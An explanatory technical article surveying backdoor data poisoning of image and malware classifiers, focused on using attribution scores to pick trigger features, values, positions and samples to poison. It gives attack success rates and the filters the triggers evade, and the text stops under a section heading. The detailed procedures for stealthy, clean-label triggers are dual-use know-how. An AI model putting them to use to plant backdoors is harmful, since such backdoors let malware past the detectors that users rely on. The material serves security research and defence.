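# Explanation-guided backdoor poisoning: using attribution to choose triggers and training samples

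## What is a backdoor, and what does an attribution map show?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. When an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. It behaves normally on every other input. The attacker usually plants the rule by altering a small part of the training set, the labelled examples from which the model learns. Most backdoor research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. These models need a lot of data, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that dataset builders collect much of it from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, so an outsider can leave altered samples where they will be collected.

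Attribution methods come from separate research into why a model produces a given output. They score how much each part of an input, or each training example, contributed to what the model does. Researchers built these methods to debug models and decide when to trust them. An attacker can use the same scores to decide what the trigger should look like, where to put it, and which training samples to alter.

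### A sticker on a stop sign

In the standard first example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a detector of US traffic signs. They took training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and added the altered copies to the training set. The yellow square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class (the class the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive), and each altered image is a poisoned sample. Because all the mislabelled images share the square, it is the easiest clue to their label, and the model learns to associate it with "speed limit".

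The backdoored detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. With a picture of a bomb or a flower as the trigger, the rates were 94.2% and 93.7%. On ordinary images, a detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy, and the three backdoored ones averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. A customer who tested only on ordinary images would probably have accepted any of the three. Checking each class separately might have raised suspicion about the bomb version, which had 76.3% accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the detector without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

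A trigger does not have to be a patch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a pattern faintly into the whole picture:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $k$ is the pattern (a Hello Kitty cartoon or an image of random noise in the experiments), and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attacker can keep $\alpha$ low in the training images, which a person might inspect, and raise it at test time, since the attack works better as $\alpha$ grows. With 115 of these blended samples in the training data, a face-recognition model identified more than 80% of triggered faces as the target person. With purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 samples were enough to raise that rate above 90%.

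### Two attacks that look similar

People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong, without touching the training data. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor attacker introduces the bug. Researchers have used eyeglasses for both kinds of attack. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier adversarial attack on face recognition needed glasses specially crafted for each wearer, while their own backdoor worked with a commodity pair that anyone who knew the secret could wear. However, the backdoor attacker needs access to both the training set and the input at test time.

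The other neighbour is poisoning that merely lowers accuracy. It needs no trigger, and its aim is a worse model across the board. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, note that such attacks tend to work only on simple models such as linear classifiers, because a large network can memorise the bad samples without losing accuracy on clean data. That same spare capacity is presumably part of what makes backdoors cheap: a network with room to memorise oddities also has room for one more rule. General sabotage is also much easier to notice, since an ordinary accuracy test will expose it. (A further variety of poisoning flips the model's answer on one chosen test image, again with no trigger.)

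### What the attacker knows and controls

Papers on backdoors differ widely in how much power they give the attacker. In *BadNets*, the attacker is the contractor who trains the model and may change anything about the training except the network's architecture, but the model must pass the customer's accuracy test on data the attacker cannot see. Gu and colleagues also considered an attacker who uploads a backdoored model for others to adapt. When they retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic sign detector on clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, so part of the backdoor had survived.

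Chen and colleagues went to the other extreme, with an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only slip in a few samples, as one dishonest member of a data-collection team could. Most later work falls between these extremes. Turner and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the training procedure and the kind of data, arguing that developers tend to reuse standard architectures and public datasets. They also tried a weaker attacker, who prepared the poisoned images with a different architecture and dataset, and found the attack less powerful but still effective. In *Narcissus* (2022), the attacker needs only representative examples of the target class.

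These assumptions matter more than usual when attribution guides the attack, because computing an attribution map requires a model. An attacker who only supplies data has no access to the victim's model, which may not exist yet, and so has to train or download a surrogate model and compute the attribution scores on that. Much of the case for attribution-guided poisoning depends on whether these scores carry over to the victim's model, which is an empirical question.

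The attacker may or may not control the labels. The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because it alters the image and also changes the label to the target class. Anyone who looks at a poisoned sample will see a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. A clean-label attack leaves the labels unchanged, so in practice the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class.

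This restriction makes the attack much harder. Turner and colleagues tested the simplest version on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes of 5,000 each. They added the trigger to correctly labelled images of one class and changed nothing else. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes. A model can recognise a photograph of a bird by the bird, so training does little to make it rely on a pattern in the corner. Turner and colleagues then distorted the images before adding the trigger, which made the bird harder to recognise and pushed the model towards the trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned samples than attacks that change labels, and have lower success rates.

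### Measuring success, and counting poisoned samples

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $T$ adds the trigger, $y$ is the true class of $x$ and $t$ is the target class. The condition after the bar is easy to overlook. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give a formula without it, averaging over all test images. On a balanced ten-class test set, a decent model with no backdoor at all would then score about 10%, just by recognising the target class's own pictures.

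Clean accuracy can also hide failure on a single class, because it is an average over all classes. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, the model came to depend on the trigger so completely that it misclassified every clean image of that class. When they poisoned fewer images, they saw no apparent effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues add a third check, the attack's success rate with a wrong trigger. This should be zero; otherwise the model has learned a broader trigger than the attacker intended, such as "any glasses".

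The poisoning rate is more confusing than either metric because papers use the term for different fractions. If an attacker poisons 500 of the 5,000 training images in one CIFAR-10 class and the training set stays the same size, the rate could be reported as 10% of that class or 1% of the whole training set.

| Convention | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target class | 500 / 5,000 | 10% |
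| Share of the whole training set | 500 / 50,000 | 1% |
| Mixing ratio (poisoned to clean samples) | 500 / 49,500 | 1.01% |

Abbasi and colleagues define the poisoning rate over the whole training set. Turner and colleagues report the rate for their clean-label attacks as a share of one class, so their 6% is 300 images, or 0.6% of CIFAR-10. When they reproduce the *BadNets* attack in the same paper, they use the whole set instead, so 75 images are 1.5% in one plot and 0.15% in another. They note this in the captions, but a reader who copies the numbers without the captions will be off by a factor of ten. *Narcissus* avoids the problem by giving both figures for a single attack, 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set.

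The mixing ratio, from *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022), is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones. If $\rho$ is the poisoned share of the whole set, the mixing ratio is $\rho/(1-\rho)$. The two are nearly equal when the share is small, so a share of 1% gives a mixing ratio of 1.01%, but a share of 20% gives 25%. Both figures also depend on whether the attacker replaces clean images or adds to them. Adding 500 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones gives a mixing ratio of exactly 1% and a share of 0.99%.

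When poisoning is confined to one class, the poisoned share of that class is larger than the poisoned share of the whole set, and the difference grows with the number of classes. With ten equal classes, the share of the class is ten times the share of the set. With a thousand, poisoning an entire class affects only 0.1% of the set, which is the most a clean-label attack confined to the target class can reach. The face-recognition attack added 57 sunglasses images to about 600,000 clean ones, or roughly 0.01% of the set. But the data covered 1,283 people, with an average of some 470 images each, so the poisoned images could easily have made up a tenth of the target person's pictures. The training procedure also drew the same number of images for each person in every pass through the data. The share within the class is therefore probably the more informative figure here, and it makes the attack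 seem much less surprising.

Two papers that both give the poisoning rate as a share of one class may still mean different things by it. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) replaced target-class images with images from other classes, which they had relabelled and given the trigger. At a rate of 10%, a tenth of the class therefore consists of these relabelled images, whereas for Turner and colleagues a tenth of the class's own images would carry the trigger. On an unbalanced set of flower photographs, the same 10% was between 1.7% and 2.5% of the whole set, depending on which flower was the target. Truong and colleagues conclude that results from different papers cannot be compared directly, because the field has no common method of poisoning. It is safest to compare the number of poisoned images, together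 with the size of the class and of the dataset.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores how much each pixel, region or feature of one input contributed to one output of the model. The methods that follow all produce such a map, but they measure different things.

Gradient saliency is the simplest. It takes the model's score for a class, $f_c$, and measures how fast the score changes when one pixel $x_i$ changes slightly:

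$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network yields the value for every pixel. However, the gradient can miss important features. If a feature has already pushed the model's score close to its maximum, changing the feature slightly barely affects the score, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing the feature would change the answer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this gradient saturation.

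Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with regions. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A_k$ of the last convolutional layer and computes a weight $w_k$ for each, by averaging the gradient of the class score $f_c$ over all $Z$ cells $p$ of the grid:

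$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_k(p)}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k A_k\right)$$

The last step keeps only regions that count in favour of the class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights the cat and the map for "dog" highlights the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues found that some pixel-level gradient methods, by contrast, gave nearly identical pictures for both. But the class-specific map is coarse. On the networks they used, the grid was 14 by 14, so each cell spans 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide, which is far larger than a trigger of three pixels by three.

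Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline $x'$, often an all-black image, and adding up gradients along the straight line from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + a(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In practice, programs approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. This property is called completeness.

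But the attributions can depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Each feature gets 1/2 with the baseline $(0,0)$, but with $(1,0)$ the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Gradient saliency gives both features 1, which adds up to twice the output. None of these results is a mistake, because each measures something different. A pixel that equals its baseline value has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so the formula always gives it a score of zero. A black square used as a trigger would therefore get no attribution against a black baseline, however heavily the model depended on it.

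SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory. It treats features as players who produce the output together, and shares out the credit with the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in $S$. The formula gives the average rise in output when feature $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

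For example, a model with two features might output 0.1 when neither is present, 0.3 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second, and 0.9 with both. If the first feature is added first, it raises the output by 0.2, and the second then adds 0.6. In the opposite order, the second adds 0.1 and the first adds 0.7. The Shapley value averages each feature's gain over the two orders, which gives (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45 for the first and (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 for the second. Together they make 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Of that rise, 0.5 appears only when both features are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. An attacker who read 0.45 as the effect of using the first feature alone would overestimate that effect, which is only 0.2.

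The exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. Practical versions therefore sample subsets or group pixels into regions, though a fast exact algorithm exists for models made of decision trees. Most models also need a complete input, so the method must define the output when only some features are known. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features. The usual shortcut fills in the missing features with values from other data, as if features were independent. When they are not, the method queries the model on inputs that could never occur.

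Because attribution involves so many choices, maps of the same prediction can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also report that one popular method, guided backpropagation, gives visually similar maps even when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. An attacker who used such a map to place a trigger would learn about the picture but very little about the model. Backdoors offer one way to test attribution methods, because if a model reacts to a known trigger, a good map of its decision should highlight that trigger. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) builds a test on this idea.

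### Attribution to training samples

The attribution methods described so far divide credit among the parts of one input to a trained model, whereas training-data attribution divides it among the samples the model learned from. For the doctored stop sign, an attribution map might highlight the yellow square, and training-data attribution should identify the poisoned images from which the model learned about yellow squares. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds of attribution use much the same techniques (removing things, taking gradients, fitting linear approximations) on different objects.

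The most direct method is leave-one-out, which trains the model on all the data, retrains it without one sample, and records the difference in its behaviour. Doing this for every training sample in CIFAR-10 takes 50,000 further training runs. Influence functions estimate the same difference without retraining, using the gradients of the loss and its second derivatives, but their derivation assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. At each training step, TracIn multiplies the gradient for a training sample with the gradient for the test input, and it adds up the products over the run. A large positive total means that learning from the sample repeatedly moved the model towards the right answer on the test input. Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to samples instead of features, which takes even more computation than leave-one-out because each subset of the data needs its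 own training run. TRAK reduces the computation by fitting a linear model of how the output depends on which samples are in the training set.

Leave-one-out can understate the influence of poisoned images. If 500 of them carry the same patch, removing one leaves 499 from which the model can learn the same rule, so the removed image's score will probably be close to zero. Data Shapley should work better because it also measures the effect of adding that image to small subsets, where it might be the only one with the patch.

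Attribution maps show which evidence a model relies on, which can help an attacker decide what to build a trigger from or where to put it. Researchers have, for example, used SHAP values to choose a trigger's features. Training-data attribution shows which samples shape the model, and researchers have used influence scores to rank candidates for poisoning. The usual alternative is random selection, which Xia and colleagues criticise for treating every poisoned sample as equally useful.

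## How can attributions pick the features that make up a trigger?

The idea of building a trigger from attribution scores comes from malware detection. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020; presented at USENIX Security 2021) used SHAP values to choose both the trigger's features and their values. The classifiers in the paper work on tabular data, where each program is a row of numbers, such as its file size, its timestamp and the number of web addresses it contains. The model labels each row malicious or benign. A trigger here is a handful of columns set to particular values.

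Security companies get many of their training files from platforms where anyone can upload a program. The platforms label each upload by running a set of antivirus engines on it, so an attacker can supply files but cannot choose their labels. This makes the attack a clean-label attack, with "benign" as the target class. The attacker uploads harmless programs that carry the trigger, waits for companies to train on them, and later releases malware with the same trigger.

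### Two strategies

Poisoned samples all share the trigger's values, so they form a dense cluster in the trigger's features. The model adjusts its decision boundary to fit this cluster, but nearby ordinary programs and all the features the attacker left unchanged counteract the adjustment.

Severi and colleagues identified two strategies for an attacker. The first is to look for a region of feature space where the model has little evidence either way, so that a modest number of poisoned samples can determine how the model classifies it. The second is to reinforce a region that the model already classifies as benign and that many real benign programs occupy. Poisoned samples there resemble the benign samples around them, but each has less influence because the model must also fit the other samples in the region.

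SHAP values help find both kinds of region. In this work, a positive value means that a feature pushed the model towards "malware" for one program, and a negative value means it pushed towards "benign".

### Scoring the features

A SHAP value describes one feature in one program, but the attacker needs features that matter across the whole dataset. Severi and colleagues therefore add up each feature's values over all the programs, in two ways. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ in program $i$, the signed and absolute sums are:

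$$L_j = \sum_i \phi_{ij} \qquad\qquad A_j = \sum_i |\phi_{ij}|$$

They call the selector based on the signed sum LargeSHAP and the one based on the absolute sum LargeAbsSHAP. The two can rank the same features in opposite orders, as in this invented example with three programs:

| Feature | SHAP values | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, −2, +0.1 | +0.1 | 4.1 |
| B | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | 3 |

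An attacker who wants influence over the model regardless of direction uses the absolute sum and picks A. One who wants a feature the model associates with benign programs looks for the most negative signed sum and picks B.

A has the largest effects in the table, but its signed sum is close to zero because +2 and −2 cancel. Severi and colleagues interpret a near-zero signed sum as a sign of weak confidence, although a feature that hardly affects any program would also have one. The absolute sum distinguishes these cases, which is presumably why they use it when they want leverage.

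### Choosing the values

The attacker must also pick a value for each feature. Severi and colleagues allow only values that already occur in benign training programs, and they propose three rules for choosing among them.

MinPopulation takes the rarest value. Few other programs have it, so there is little to compete with the poisoned samples. CountSHAP does roughly the opposite and looks for common values that lean benign. It picks the value $v$ that minimises

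$$\frac{\alpha}{c_v} + \beta\sum_{i:\,x_i=v}\phi_i$$

where $c_v$ is the number of times the value occurs, the sum runs over the programs that have it, and both weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 1 in the experiments. CountAbsSHAP is the same except that it adds up $|\phi_i|$, so it favours values that push the model in neither direction.

That small change strongly affects which values are chosen. Suppose one value occurs once, with an absolute SHAP value of 0.02, and so scores 1.02. Another occurs 200 times at 0.001 each and scores 0.005 + 0.2 = 0.205. A third occurs 20,000 times, also at 0.001 each, and scores about 20. CountAbsSHAP picks the second, which has the lowest score. It avoids the rarest values but also penalises very common ones, since every extra program adds to the sum. With CountSHAP, every extra benign-leaning program makes the sum more negative, which favours common benign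 values.

### Independent and combined selection

The independent strategy takes the features with the largest absolute sums, then chooses a value for each one separately, using either MinPopulation or CountAbsSHAP. The chosen values may therefore never occur together. Severi and colleagues found that after three or four features, no real program matched the trigger.

The combined strategy builds the trigger one feature at a time:

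1. Pick the feature with the most negative signed sum.
2. Pick a value for it with CountSHAP.
3. Discard every program that does not have this value.
4. Repeat on the remaining programs until the trigger is large enough.

Suppose six of ten benign programs contain no web addresses and five have version number 14, but only one has both. Independent selection could easily put both values in the trigger. Combined selection, after choosing "no web addresses", would look only at those six programs and choose a version number common among them. With combined selection, hundreds or thousands of real programs matched the whole trigger, even when it had 32 features.

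### Results on malware classifiers

The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs with 2,351 features each. Its training set has 600,000 labelled programs, half of them benign, and its test set has 200,000. The attacked models were LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a four-layer neural network.

With a trigger of eight features and 6,000 poisoned samples (1% of the training set, or about 2% of the benign class), the best independent strategy cut LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware to 2.8%. Severi and colleagues count only malware that a clean model recognises, so the ASR was 97.2%. Clean accuracy stayed near 98.6%. The table gives the ASR for eight-feature triggers as the number of poisoned samples grows, averaged over five runs.

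| Poisoned samples | Share of whole set | Independent, CountAbsSHAP | Independent, MinPopulation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.25% | 69.1% | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | 89.9% | 79.4% | 62.7% |
| 6,000 | 1% | 97.2% | 85.1% | 76.3% |
| 12,000 | 2% | 99.96% | 98.1% | 82.2% |

Trigger size mattered about as much as the number of poisoned samples. With 1% of the whole set poisoned, a four-feature trigger chosen with CountAbsSHAP reached only 59.7%, while all three strategies exceeded 99.8% with 16-feature triggers.

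The neural network was harder to backdoor. With 16 features and the same 6,000 poisoned samples, the CountAbsSHAP strategy had an ASR of 63.2%, and it took 128 features to reach 98.3%. Oddly, the ASR with 16 features fell as poisoning increased, from 79.0% at 3,000 poisoned samples to 46.2% at 12,000. Severi and colleagues say only that trigger size mattered more than the number of poisoned samples.

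The combined strategy did best on the neural network, with 88.9% at 16 features, but much of that success may not come from poisoning. Its ASR barely moved between 3,000 and 12,000 poisoned samples (88.3% and 89.4%), which is strange if the model learns the trigger from those samples. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, put combined triggers on malware and tested a similar, unpoisoned neural network on it. The network's accuracy was 25.8% with eight features and 19.3% with 16. With independent triggers, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

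The combined strategy selects features and values that the model already associates with benign programs, so adding enough of them to malware will fool the model without any poisoning. The trigger is therefore partly an adversarial example. An attack success rate measured only after poisoning includes both this effect and the backdoor's, so a fair test would also report the trigger's success rate on a clean model.

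Severi and colleagues also tried the combined strategy with 30-feature triggers on other file types. On a set of 10,000 PDF files, poisoning 1.5% of the training data gave an average ASR of 78.9% against a random forest, though results varied a lot at lower poisoning rates. On Android apps, poisoning 2% gave an ASR of 57.1% against a linear classifier.

### Weaker attackers

All the EMBER results above assume an attacker who can compute SHAP values on the victim's own model and change any feature, but an attacker is unlikely to have either ability in practice.

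Attribution scores from a surrogate model also produced effective triggers. A 16-feature combined trigger computed on the neural network lowered LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82 percentage points when 1% of the whole training set was poisoned. Triggers computed on LightGBM itself had near-total success. Because the two models are so different, the result is still fairly strong evidence that the attacker does not need the victim's model. Access to the full training set mattered even less. An attacker who computed the trigger from 20% of the data, using the same type of model as the victim, did only about four points worse.

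Restricting the features weakened the attack much more. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which maps many properties of a file to a fixed set of counts, so an attacker cannot easily set them to chosen values. Others depend on one another. This left Severi and colleagues with 17 features they could change independently. Using only these features and poisoning 1% of the whole training set, the undefended ASR on LightGBM was 44.2% with CountAbsSHAP, 40.7% with MinPopulation and 16.8% with the combined strategy.

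They describe the loss as slight, which seems to understate it, but add that doubling the poison to 2% brought LightGBM results close to the unrestricted attacker's at 1%. The numbers are also noisy. An attacker with the same 17 features who could only query the model averaged 55.4%, better than the 44.2% of an attacker with full access in the other experiment. With every handicap at once (a surrogate, a fifth of the data, 17 features and the combined strategy), accuracy on triggered malware fell by about 11 points at 1% and 40 points at 4%.

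### Force and stealth

Severi and colleagues then tried to remove the poisoned samples before training. The most effective filter was Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random again and again and flags the points that end up alone after few splits. They ran it on the 32 most important features, with the 17-feature triggers and 6,000 poisoned samples:

| Model | Strategy | ASR before | Poisoned samples removed | Clean benign samples removed | ASR after |
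|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Independent, MinPopulation | 40.7% | 6,000 | 11,184 | 0.8% |
| LightGBM | Independent, CountAbsSHAP | 44.2% | 6,000 | 11,480 | 0.8% |
| LightGBM | Combined | 16.8% | 204 | 8,927 | 16.3% |
| Neural network | Independent, MinPopulation | 59.0% | 6,000 | 14,512 | 0.01% |
| Neural network | Combined | 15.4% | 175 | 13,289 | 19.7% |

Isolation Forest also removed all 6,000 poisoned samples for CountAbsSHAP on the neural network, but it did no better than chance against the combined strategy. On LightGBM it discarded 3.4% of that strategy's poisoned samples and about 3% of the clean benign ones. Two filters adapted from image defences, one spectral and one based on clustering, did not isolate the combined strategy's samples either.

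Isolation Forest also needed to be limited to the right features. When run on all of them, it found only about 1% of the poisoned samples. A defender who expects the attacker to choose important features can rank the features in the same way and search among the top-ranked ones.

The independent triggers are more effective but easier to detect because their values form a combination that no ordinary program has. Nothing in the clean data contradicts the rule the attacker wants the model to learn, but the poisoned samples are outliers. The combined trigger produces samples that resemble many ordinary programs, which makes it harder to detect but also weaker. The version that escaped the filter got only about one in six malicious programs past LightGBM.

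Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, tested this trade-off again on two newer versions of EMBER (2018 and 2024). They kept the trigger's features fixed (17 and 19 of them, chosen by absolute SHAP) and changed only the rule for choosing values. The victim model was LightGBM, and they poisoned 1% of the whole training set using randomly selected benign programs. "Found" is the share of poisoned samples that Isolation Forest flagged.

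| Value rule | 2018: ASR | 2018: found | 2024: ASR | 2024: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation | 77.7% | 100% | 15.7% | 100% |
| CountAbsSHAP | 69.7% | 100% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Combined | 46.9% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| CountAbsSHAP with co-occurrence | 28.8% | 3.6% | 11.4% | 2.8% |

Every row used the same features, so the difference in stealth must come from their values and whether those values occur together in real programs. The low figures for 2024 suggest that the original results may not be typical.

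However, choosing which samples to poison can recover much of the attack success that a stealthier trigger loses. When Utomo and colleagues poisoned benign programs that resembled malware, rather than randomly chosen ones, the co-occurrence rule in the last row reached an ASR of 98.9% on the 2024 data, and Isolation Forest found only 10.3% of the poisoned samples. On the 2018 data, the rule reached 79.3% with 1.1% found, though this ASR varied widely over the three runs.

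Escaping one filter is also fairly weak evidence of stealth. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) grouped the benign-labelled programs by their most important features and assumed that the largest group was clean. They trained a model on that group and the malware, added the groups that the model fit best, retrained, and repeated. The model tended to fit poisoned groups poorly until late in the process. With 4% of the whole set poisoned, removing the suspicious groups cut the ASR from 98.7% to 7.0% for independent triggers and from 49.0% to 1.5% for combined ones.

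The drawback was a false-alarm rate of 2.0% to 2.4% on benign programs, which would probably be too high for a commercial product. Keeping the suspicious programs and overwriting their important features gave fewer false alarms, but it raised the combined attack's ASR from 9.1% to 36.0% when 1% of the set was poisoned.

A defender can also inspect the finished model. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested the combined attack, with 17 features and 4% of the training set poisoned, against MNTD, a detector trained on thousands of backdoored and clean models to tell them apart. MNTD achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Evidently, a trigger that blends into the data can still make the backdoored model detectable.

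### Does the attacker need SHAP?

Severi and colleagues compared their SHAP strategies with one another, but not with choosing features at random or by some simpler rule, so it is unclear how much the attributions contributed.

Tian and colleagues argue that rarity matters more than a feature's attribution. Their selector doesn't use attribution. It looks for features where most programs fall in one narrow range of values, and picks a value from the emptiest part of the remaining range. They compared it with the SHAP triggers on a neural network trained on EMBER, using eight features and poisoning the 300 benign programs most similar to malware (0.1% of the benign class). The rarity-based trigger had an ASR of 98.7%, compared with 87.8% for CountAbsSHAP and 52.9% for the combined strategy. But when they restricted the trigger to editable features and moved it from a neural network to LightGBM,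 their selector had no clear advantage.

Results on other kinds of tabular data are similarly mixed. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested each numerical feature in turn as a trigger by setting it to a value 10% beyond its normal range. In all but one case, poisoning 3% of the training set was enough for an ASR near 100%, even with the worst feature. At much lower rates the choice of feature mattered, and a poor one could need at least twenty times as much poisoned data as a good one. More important features made better triggers on a particle-physics dataset and a synthetic one, but the pattern was inconsistent elsewhere. Features with tightly clustered values also tended to work better than those with evenly spread values, which fits the argument about rarity.

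*CatBack* (2025) describes an earlier attack on tabular data that deliberately used the six least important features. In contrast, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues report that triggers that avoided relevant features usually failed in earlier work on network traffic.

These findings may be compatible. A value that never occurs in clean data is so distinctive that almost any feature can work in a trigger if enough samples are poisoned. Attribution should help most when the attacker can poison only a few samples, cannot change labels and must use ordinary values. The malware attacks meet the last two conditions, so SHAP probably helped there. But the rarity of the values seems to explain much of the success of the independent triggers.

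### From columns to pixels

An image attacker faces the same choice between a pattern that stands out and one that resembles the target class. Image triggers can also fool a clean model, especially if they are made from features typical of the target class.

Adding up SHAP values over a dataset is harder to transfer to images. It works for a table because a column, such as file size, means the same thing in every row. The pixel in the fifth row and fifth column may be sky in one photograph and feathers in the next, so its total is not very informative about either. Convolutional networks also recognise many patterns wherever they appear, and they usually respond to arrangements of neighbouring pixels. Tabular features have no neighbours in this sense, as Pleiter and colleagues point out, and each has its own range of plausible values.

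The combined strategy would probably fail on raw pixels because it keeps only samples that share an exact value. Few photographs have exactly the same colour at several chosen positions, so it would run out of images after a pixel or two. However, an image attacker can set any pixel to any colour without breaking the file, so the restriction that most weakened the malware attack doesn't apply. Researchers have used SHAP to choose trigger positions in signals and images, but for photographs it probably makes more sense to choose a region of one image, or a position that shows the same thing across a class, such as the eyes in a set of centred faces.

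## Does a trigger work better where the attribution map is high?

In a table of malware features, attribution scores help an attacker choose columns. In an image, they can help choose a place. Many image attacks put the trigger in a corner, where it is easy to add and stays clear of the subject. A map-guided attack looks for the part of the picture that matters most to the model and puts the trigger there. The usual procedure has four steps:

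1. Train or download a surrogate model.
2. Compute an attribution map for each image that will carry the trigger.
3. Turn the map into a region, either by sliding a trigger-sized window over it and keeping the position with the highest average score, or by keeping every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. Put the trigger in that region.

With a threshold $\tau$, the triggered image is

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot t, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A_{ij} > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

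where $A$ is the map, $t$ is the trigger pattern and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A lower threshold gives a larger trigger, so this method changes the trigger's size and shape as well as its position.

The attacker can also average the maps over many inputs and use one position for all of them. This works best when the inputs are aligned. If each input has its own position, the attacker also needs a new map for every test input, which is awkward for a physical trigger filmed by a moving camera, because the angle changes in each frame.

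### Covering the evidence, or pushing where the model is sensitive

Researchers give two reasons for expecting a trigger to work better where attribution is high. One is that the trigger covers the evidence for the true class. If a patch hides a bird's head, the image contains less evidence for "bird" to compete with the trigger. Turner and colleagues distorted their images before adding the trigger for a similar reason. Grad-CAM is well suited to choosing where to put the patch because it marks the regions that count in favour of a class.

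The other reason is that a change of the same size affects the output more in some places than in others, so a small trigger should go where the gradient is largest. Gradient saliency measures this sensitivity directly.

The two ideas can lead to different trigger positions. An attacker who wants to cover the evidence would put the trigger on the bird, but a saliency map can miss a bird that the model recognises with great confidence, because of gradient saturation. If the trigger works by covering the evidence, a blank patch over the bird should produce part of the trigger's effect. A faint trigger that leaves the bird visible should also work well if what matters is the model's sensitivity to that region.

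A trigger might also work better outside the important regions. The model already uses features in those regions to recognise something, so a trigger placed there has to compete with them, while a patch on plain background does not.

### Changing only the position

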